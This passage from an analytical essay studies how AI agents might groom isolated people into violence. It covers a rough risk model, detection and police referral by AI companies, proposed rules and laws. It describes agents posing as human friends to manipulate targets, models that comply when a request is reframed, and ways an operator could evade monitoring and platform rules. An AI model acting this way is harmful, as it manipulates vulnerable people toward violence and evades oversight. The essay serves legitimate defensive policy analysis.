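Errors in different terms of an estimate also compound. Herley describes a scammer who thinks victims are ten times more common than they are, expects five times too much money from each and overrates the accuracy of the screen. The scammer's actual return is nearly 7,000 times smaller than expected. Analysts can overestimate or underestimate a threat in the same way.

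Experiments and romance scams provide some evidence on trust, showing that an AI can win it from people willing to talk. Islamic State's virtual planners provide a rough guide to the chance of acting. About 89% of their plots failed, so 11% might be more realistic than 50%, and that change alone would cut the result from 0.225 to about 0.05.

The number of susceptible people and their chance of agreeing to an attack are much more uncertain. Researchers can't infer from the number of past attackers how many people an agent could have brought to violence, and they can't ethically measure how often trust in an agent leads someone to agree. The chance of agreeing is the more troubling gap because defensible guesses include both 0.1%, which would make the campaign almost harmless, and 25%, which would make it a serious danger.

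Susceptibility also changes over time. If 100 people are susceptible at any moment and each remains so for three months, about 400 people will become susceptible each year. An agent that operates for a long time therefore has more people to target, but if it needs six months to build a relationship, it may fail because the person recovers after three.

### Efficiency or transformation?

Analysts disagree about how much AI would change recruitment. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo argues that labour has been the main limit. Aman Abdurrahman, the founder of a pro-Islamic State group in Indonesia, became known in the early 2010s for translating jihadist works from Arabic while in prison. A group that wants to reach Indonesians can now use AI to translate such works. Yeo expects AI agents to reduce the labour needed for personal recruitment in a similar way. But a recruiter has to do more than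 produce readable text, because recruitment succeeds only if another person does something dangerous.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues more broadly that AI narrows the gap between small and large organisations, so that a handful of committed people can do what once took an intelligence service. This supports Yeo's point about labour. However, Hadley worries more about people who radicalise themselves with AI than about those a recruiter directs.

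Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the main opposing case in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*. They consider AI's affordances, meaning what it allows people to do whether or not its designers intended it, and assess its capability, availability and effect. They conclude that AI is widely available to terrorists and makes propaganda and research more efficient, but they see little evidence that it changes the nature of terrorism. Chatbots that radicalise people are conceivable, they write, but nobody has shown how to automate such a messy process.

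Two of their arguments apply directly to the model. The first is that attention is scarce. When everybody can produce endless messages, people ignore more of them, so the chance that a person engages may fall as the number of contacts rises. An operator who sends ten times as many messages could then get much less than ten times the result.

The second argument is that people resist persuasion and interpret messages through their existing beliefs and relationships. It is less convincing for grooming because it rests mostly on research into mass media. A groomer builds a relationship with the target, and AI has shifted people's opinions considerably in experiments with two-way conversation.

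Glazzard and colleagues also recall earlier warnings that proved exaggerated. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation. This is a good reason to be wary of frightening scenarios, though the comparison is imperfect because cyber-attacks used to require rare technical skill, as Yeo points out, and friendly conversation doesn't.

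Hadley accepts most of their reasoning but draws a different conclusion. They say terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, and he replies that an open-weight model without safeguards is all of these. His reply is a fair argument that terrorists could adopt such a model, but it doesn't show that the model could talk anyone into an attack.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to ADF Magazine (2026), Hadley himself said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities" rather than to revolutionise what they could do. Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treats the alarming and reassuring views as ideal types, and many analysts fall between them. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effects to be "cumulative rather than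 revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but add that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects.

Hall's 2025 report was more sceptical. According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*, he considered the threat from generative AI theoretical until there was more evidence of its use. Attackers' use of chatbots for planning is now well documented, so "theoretical" no longer describes the threat across terrorism in general, though it still fits automated grooming fairly well.

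In this model, automation could greatly increase the expected number of attacks even if grooming worked no better on each person. If a human recruiter has time to approach nine susceptible people and an agent can approach 90, and each person is still as likely to carry out an attack, the expected number of attacks rises tenfold. This could make the plan feasible for a recruiter who would otherwise need decades to approach that many people.

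But the gain is limited by the number of susceptible people, which AI agents don't control. Once an agent has approached all 100 susceptible people, faster software adds nothing until others become susceptible. Several operators working in the same population would also compete for the same few targets.

If the invented numbers held for five billion people, a campaign would be 500 times larger and cause about 112 attacks. It would also generate about 5,000 reports, and the agent would have to pass as a friend in hundreds of languages and cultures.

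### States, groups and individuals

The same agent would be more useful to some operators than to others, because they differ in what they lack and in how much being reported would harm them.

States already have staff and money, so labour limits them less. Iran, for example, has run a sustained online campaign to recruit Israelis since October 2023, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Iranian agents have offered people money to photograph sensitive places, hide weapons and carry out murders. By July 2026, Israeli prosecutors had brought indictments in more than 60 cases.

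The method depends on "fishing expeditions and luck". In May 2026, thousands of Israelis received text messages that openly offered to pay them for intelligence work. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Israeli security service official, said his wife was getting one every other day, and that Iran might consider the campaign a success if it recruited one or two people out of thousands.

A state that sends such messages to the families of security officials clearly isn't worried that someone will report them. Its officers are safe abroad and lose little when a recruit is exposed. Arrests don't seem to have stopped the campaign either. In December 2026, Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reported the arrest of six more Israelis, including a soldier, on suspicion of taking photographs and spying for Iran. But these cases can't give us a figure for the model, because most of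 the known tasks were much less serious than murder and nobody has published how many people Iran approached.

States have other reasons for restraint. CSIS notes that they usually prefer deniable actions that won't provoke a stronger enemy, and may not want to give armed groups AI systems that those groups could use in unexpected ways. Iran's requests for murders suggest that this restraint weakens during open conflict. States can also pay people or have callers deceive them, as Russia's phone fraudsters do. AI might help states use these proven methods in more languages and at greater volume. They may not need to spend months befriending someone.

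Violent groups can offer a cause that people already admire, which a state's paymaster or a lone operator can't easily do. Their supporters are much more likely to be susceptible than the general public. If 100 susceptible people were among 10,000 supporters instead of 10 million strangers, a group could reach all 100 with 10,000 contacts and expect about one report at the earlier rate. But the police watch such communities closely, so the real risk of exposure would be higher.

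A group could also damage its reputation by using AI. Glazzard and colleagues, like Hall, doubt that jihadist movements would accept an algorithm as a religious authority. They cite the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists seem not to be using generative AI, apparently because they don't need it. But CSIS repeats a report that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered a guide to radicalising people with chatbots. A group could also reduce the damage to its reputation by using AI secretly for early conversations and leaving doctrine to people.

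Individuals acting alone would gain the most from automation relative to what they can do now, since one person can't sustain hundreds of friendships. But they would have the least to offer at the later stages, with no money, weapons or organisation behind them. If someone reported them, the police could find them, and they would have no foreign government to protect them.

In the example, an individual who contacted 1,000 of the flagged people could expect 0.002 attacks, or one attack for every 445 such attempts. An attack on a particular victim would take about 4,450 attempts if only one in ten of the people willing to attack somebody would agree to attack that victim.

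That makes any one individual unlikely to cause an attack, but many individuals could try. A thousand of them, each contacting 1,000 different people in a large enough population, would together cause about two attacks. The danger from this kind of operator therefore depends on how many people would want to try, which nobody has measured either.

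## What could detect or interrupt it?

Different people are in a position to notice each stage of the chain.

| Stage | Who could notice | What they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Platforms whose profiles the agent searches | Accounts that read unusual numbers of profiles |
| Making contact | Messaging and gaming platforms, and the target | Linked accounts that write to many strangers |
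| Gaining trust | Family and friends | A close new friend whom nobody has met |
| Changing beliefs or creating pressure | Family, teachers and prevention services | New hostility, fear or secrecy |
| Obtaining agreement | The AI company | Talk of a particular attack |
| The act | Police, family and friends | Preparations and leakage |

An AI company could in principle see every stage, because the operator's instructions and the target's replies both pass through its model. If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, the company sees nothing, and detection depends on the other parties listed in the table.

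### When does an AI company tell the police?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent users. Automated systems scan conversations and behaviour for warning signs. Trained reviewers read what the systems flag and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

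OpenAI applied a stricter test to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. In June 2025 its reviewers banned the account but did not report it, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, explained this in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack. By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account if it found it today.

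O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have adopted them before the attack. The letter doesn't mention whether anyone applied them to accounts the company had already banned. When a company lowers its threshold, it has good reason to review cases it closed under the old one.

The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the conversations continued in the lead-up to the attack. The eight months between the ban and the shooting are therefore much weaker evidence against the chatbot's influence than they seem.

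OpenAI promised Canada better detection of banned users who return, and a direct line to the Canadian police. In October 2026, it also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence.

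Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. In September, a Florida woman threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the Florida case.

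Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that Anthropic's support documents allow it to disclose a user's information in an emergency that may cause imminent death or physical harm. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who makes that decision, how quickly they make it, or what threshold they use.

The 21 American prosecutors who wrote to AI companies on 3 December 2026 asked for specific safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026):

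- Chatbots should refuse information that could help with gun violence, such as how to buy a gun without a background check.
- If a user shows an interest in firearms and an intention to hurt anyone, the chatbot should switch to a crisis mode that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation role play.
- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team.
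- Companies should publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The crisis mode addresses a weakness seen in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, where models complied far more often when testers changed only the stated reason for a request. But the proposals concern guns, and a groomer's agent might discuss friendship and grievances for months before anyone mentioned a weapon.

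### Missed threats, false alarms and privacy

A company searching for would-be attackers faces the same base-rate problem as an operator searching for targets. Suppose 100 people among 100 million users are planning an attack, and the automated system flags 90 of them and one in 1,000 other users. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations, of which 90 would be real cases. If they then reported 60 of the 90 and one in 500 of the rest, the police would receive 260 reports. Fewer than a quarter would concern a real plan, and the company would have missed 40 of the 100 planners.

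These numbers are invented because companies don't publish the real ones. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plans. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no count of arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were groundless and how many attackers the company had seen but not reported.

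A false alarm can do serious harm. The woman in Florida told investigators she used Claude as a diary, but she faces up to 15 years in prison. The man in San Francisco said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not charged him. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

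The chatbot's replies matter in grooming cases because they would show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested violence. Investigators who saw only the target's messages could wrongly conclude that someone under heavy pressure had come up with the plan.

Fear of being reported to the police may also stop someone from confiding in a chatbot that would have calmed them down, or lead them to a private model that nobody monitors. A low threshold for reporting could therefore make the remaining evidence harder to find, but a high threshold repeats the mistake OpenAI made in June 2025.

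### Would monitoring catch an operator?

An operator's account should look different from a lone user's because it would contain instructions to cultivate someone and messages from many people who don't know they are talking to a machine. Such evidence is more incriminating than an angry remark, and discovering one account could expose every person the operator is targeting through it.

Early grooming conversations would be friendly, and no single message in them would indicate an imminent risk. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise danger that emerges only across a long conversation or several separate ones. It has published no test of whether ChatGPT can detect a patient groomer who hides their purpose.

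Banning the account may also be the wrong response, at least on its own. Dukić and colleagues argue that this can only delay the harm, since the user can move to another system. An operator who loses an account still has the targets' contact details and can carry on with an open-weight model. The company would do more good by preserving the records and giving them to the police, who could then warn the targets.

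### Should AI agents be allowed to write to strangers?

In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo proposes stopping the scheme at first contact. Laws would forbid AI agents from contacting people who had not asked to hear from them and from running invented personas on the open web. Developers would also have to prevent their agents from creating social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or posing as people.

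An operator who wants someone killed won't obey Yeo's rule about messaging, so the benefit would come from enforcement by others, such as platforms. At present a platform has to decide whether a friendly stranger means harm, which is almost impossible to tell from a greeting. Under the rule, it would only have to decide whether the stranger is an undisclosed machine, and could then remove the account without knowing its purpose.

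An operator could get around the rule by having the target write first. Date Bait, the fake dating service, used advertisements to get men to message its chatbot, so the AI never made an unsolicited approach. An operator could also have a person send the first message and then hand over to the agent. But advertising leaves payment records, and having a person write first brings back some of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

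Yeo's ban would cover benign outreach too. A charity could not use an agent to write to people who had posted about suicide, and a prevention service could not use one to approach people drifting toward violence. The ban would also affect small businesses and researchers who write to strangers for ordinary reasons. A narrower rule could ban only concealed agents, and let identified organisations send such messages if the agent disclosed that it was an AI. That would keep most of the protection, because a groomer would have to reveal that it was an AI and who was behind it, which is much of what it would need to hide.

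### Should accounts belong to verified people?

Yeo also wants platforms to link each online persona to a human being. This would make it harder to run hundreds of false friends and help the police identify who was behind them. The link would not prove who writes the messages, because an operator could buy, steal or rent accounts that real people had verified. Organised fraudsters and intelligence services could do this more easily than one person with a grudge.

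South Korea tried something similar in 2007, when it began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. The share of abusive comments reportedly fell by less than one percentage point in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down as a violation of free speech. The law targeted abusive comments rather than fake friends, so its failure doesn't settle how well verification would work against grooming, but the theft does show the risk of keeping a large store of identities.

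Much of that burden would fall on people who need anonymity, such as dissidents, people hiding from a violent partner and teenagers with questions they can't ask at home. Some of them are also the isolated people an operator might look for. A less intrusive version would let a trusted body confirm that an account belongs to a real person without telling the platform who that person is. This would limit the number of accounts each person could hold but do less to help the police find an operator.

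Platforms can act without knowing anyone's name. In the invented campaign of about 100,000 contacts, the operator could expect around ten reports. If the agent spread its messages over 100 accounts, a platform that closed only the reported accounts would leave at least 90 running. To find the rest, it would have to trace what the accounts had in common. On encrypted services the platform cannot read the messages, but it can still see how many strangers an account writes to and act on what recipients report.

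### Family, friends and the police

Once a target trusts the agent, the people around the target are best placed to notice a problem. Research on leakage found that most lone attackers had let others know what they believed, though far fewer had revealed a specific plan. But people who notice something may not act on it.

The best evidence that reporting prevents attacks comes from schools. In 2021 the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center published a study of 67 plots against American schools that failed because someone intervened. The plotters had usually told others what they intended, and fellow students often reported them. The study included only plots that someone discovered, so it can't show how many others went undetected.

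People find it harder to report a friend or a son. Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in Britain and Australia about what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Most would try to deal with it themselves and go to the police only as a last resort, largely out of concern for that person. They might come forward sooner if they could ask for advice somewhere without starting a criminal case.

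A family also has to recognise the grooming, and a sudden devotion to an online friend who never appears in person may look like an ordinary romance or a fraud. Treating it as a fraud would be useful, because the advice is much the same, which is to talk to someone else before doing what the friend asks. That won't always work. In the Russian arson cases, a son and an employer told targets that the callers were lying, and the targets carried on. Since those callers usually took people's savings first, a bank that delayed a suspicious transfer might sometimes have interrupted the scheme earlier than any relative could.

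When someone does report a worry, a threat assessment team can judge whether a person who has made a threat is likely to carry it out, and arrange help. These teams include people like teachers, psychologists and police officers. In a trial published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia randomly assigned 40 schools to use this method or carry on as before. In the schools that used it, students who had made threats were considerably more likely to receive counselling, and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on attacks.

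There is less evidence on programmes against radicalisation. A 2021 review for the Campbell Collaboration, which assembles research on social policy, looked for tests of programmes in which police work with other agencies. It found only one study that could help show whether these programmes reduce radicalisation.

Britain's Prevent programme takes referrals of people who may be drawn into terrorism. Schools had referred Axel Rudakubana to it three times before he murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, and officials closed his case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology. One failure doesn't show how well the programme works overall, because its successes are invisible. But a target who is acting out of loneliness, fear or a need for money may have no ideology either, and a service that looks mainly for beliefs could miss them.

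The police could also use decoy accounts to detect agents. Officers already pose as extremists to find would-be attackers, and they could pose as the lonely or angry people a groomer looks for. If one in 10,000 of the profiles that appealed to an operator were a decoy, a campaign that contacted 100,000 profiles would reach about ten decoys and would almost certainly reach at least one. A campaign that contacted only 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of reaching one, so decoys would work best against the largest campaigns. The police would need an exemption from any rule that tied every account to a real person, and after finding an agent they would still have to find its operator.

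### Could a chatbot talk someone down?

Dukić and colleagues propose that AI companies supplement refusals and bans by having chatbots calm worrying conversations and direct users to help well before the risk becomes imminent. They also suggest trials in which AI helps services such as Prevent with simple tasks, with staff supervising and outsiders evaluating. Claude consistently calmed conversations in their tests, so the first proposal is technically possible.

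It is unclear whether referring users to professional help prevents violence. OpenAI, the defendant in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, has told a court that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If these figures are right, hundreds of recommendations that the user could ignore did not stop the attack. The refusals might have been more useful as a warning, since a reviewer who saw 1,800 of them would have had reason to look closely even if no single message met the threshold. Referral could work better if the chatbot offered to connect the user to a person immediately, but nobody has shown this for people considering an attack.

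An operator's agent would not be designed to calm its target, but the target may also use an ordinary chatbot for homework or advice and might mention the new friend there. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. A chatbot that recognised the signs of grooming could give a second opinion to an isolated person with nobody else to ask, though a sycophantic one might encourage the friendship.

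### Which laws would reach an operator?

Most legal proposals about chatbots concern the companies that supply them. The table shows whom each of the main laws and proposals could reach.

| Law or proposal | The operator | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Existing crimes of incitement and solicitation | Yes, if the police can find them | Rarely |
| Hall's proposed offence | Yes, if the software promotes racial hatred | Possibly, if it supplies such software |
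| Yeo's ban on first contact by AI agents | Yes, if it punishes users as well as suppliers | Yes |
| Britain's plan to regulate standalone chatbots | No | Yes |
| The EU's ban on manipulative AI | In principle | Yes |
| American lawsuits over a duty to warn | No | Yes, if courts accept the duty |
| California's law on companion chatbots | No | Yes |

Asking someone to commit murder is a crime in most countries, even if the person never does it, and using software to ask doesn't change that. The schoolboy in Blackburn pleaded guilty to inciting terrorism on the other side of the world. The usual obstacle is finding the operator or persuading another country to hand them over. Russian courts have convicted many of the people who lit fires for phone fraudsters, but they seldom name the fraudsters who called in their verdicts.

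Hall addressed a different gap, where a chatbot radicalises someone and no human is responsible for its words. He recommended that the British government consider a new offence based on race hatred. It would presumably apply to people who make or share software designed to stir up such hatred, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had intended a particular conversation. Race hatred also has an established meaning in British law, whereas Hall notes that proposals to ban groups for "extremism" tend to fail because they lack a workable definition. Prosecutors could use the offence against an operator before any attack took place, but not against one who wanted revenge or worked for a foreign state, unless the agent also promoted racial hatred.

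Britain's Online Safety Act makes platforms assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorist material. Parliament designed it for services where users see each other's content, and Dukić and colleagues say standalone chatbots mostly fall outside it. The government declined to support House of Lords amendments that would have imposed specific duties on chatbots, and is instead looking to bring chatbots within the Act. Dukić and colleagues want the regulator, Ofcom, to require tests of long conversations and set stricter rules for chatbots that people use as companions. They also want a narrow legal threshold for when a company must or may report a user, with privacy safeguards.

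These changes would help someone like Chail, who chose a companion app for himself. They would do less against an operator's agent, which would reach its targets through a messaging or social media platform. The Act already applies to those platforms and treats what a user's bot posts as that user's content, so enforcing the existing duties may matter more against such an agent than closing the gap.

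The EU's AI Act contains the closest legal description of the threat. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, including harm to others. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans cover people who use such systems as well as those who sell them.

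The penalties are fines, though, which would hardly deter someone already risking a murder charge. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, and a lone operator might try to rely on that. In practice, it would mainly affect companies with customers and assets in Europe. For most chatbots it mainly requires transparency, which Dukić and colleagues think does little about harm that builds up through a relationship.

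In the United States, lawsuits are testing whether an AI company has a duty to warn. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the authorities before the Tumbler Ridge attack (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The local school board joined the suit, which relies on California law. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

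The nearest precedent is a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that it has no comparable duty. Unlike a therapist, who has professional training and knows the patient, a company has only an account and a transcript to go on. But OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge transcript and debated what to do about it. If the courts accept a duty, companies will probably report more people to protect themselves, and false alarms will rise too.

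British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to hold AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

State laws have so far focused on other dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear that the companion is artificial and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, but not for users who threaten others. People harmed by a violation can sue. An older Californian law forbids anyone to use a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. If that ban were extended to bots that encourage violence, it would apply directly to whoever operates them.

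It is much less clear who would be responsible for harm involving an open-weight model. Dukić and colleagues note that it could be the user, the model's developer or the app store that distributed it, and that the law has not settled how to divide responsibility among them. If the original developer were liable for everything strangers do with a free model, developers might stop releasing such models, including those that researchers and small companies depend on, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.
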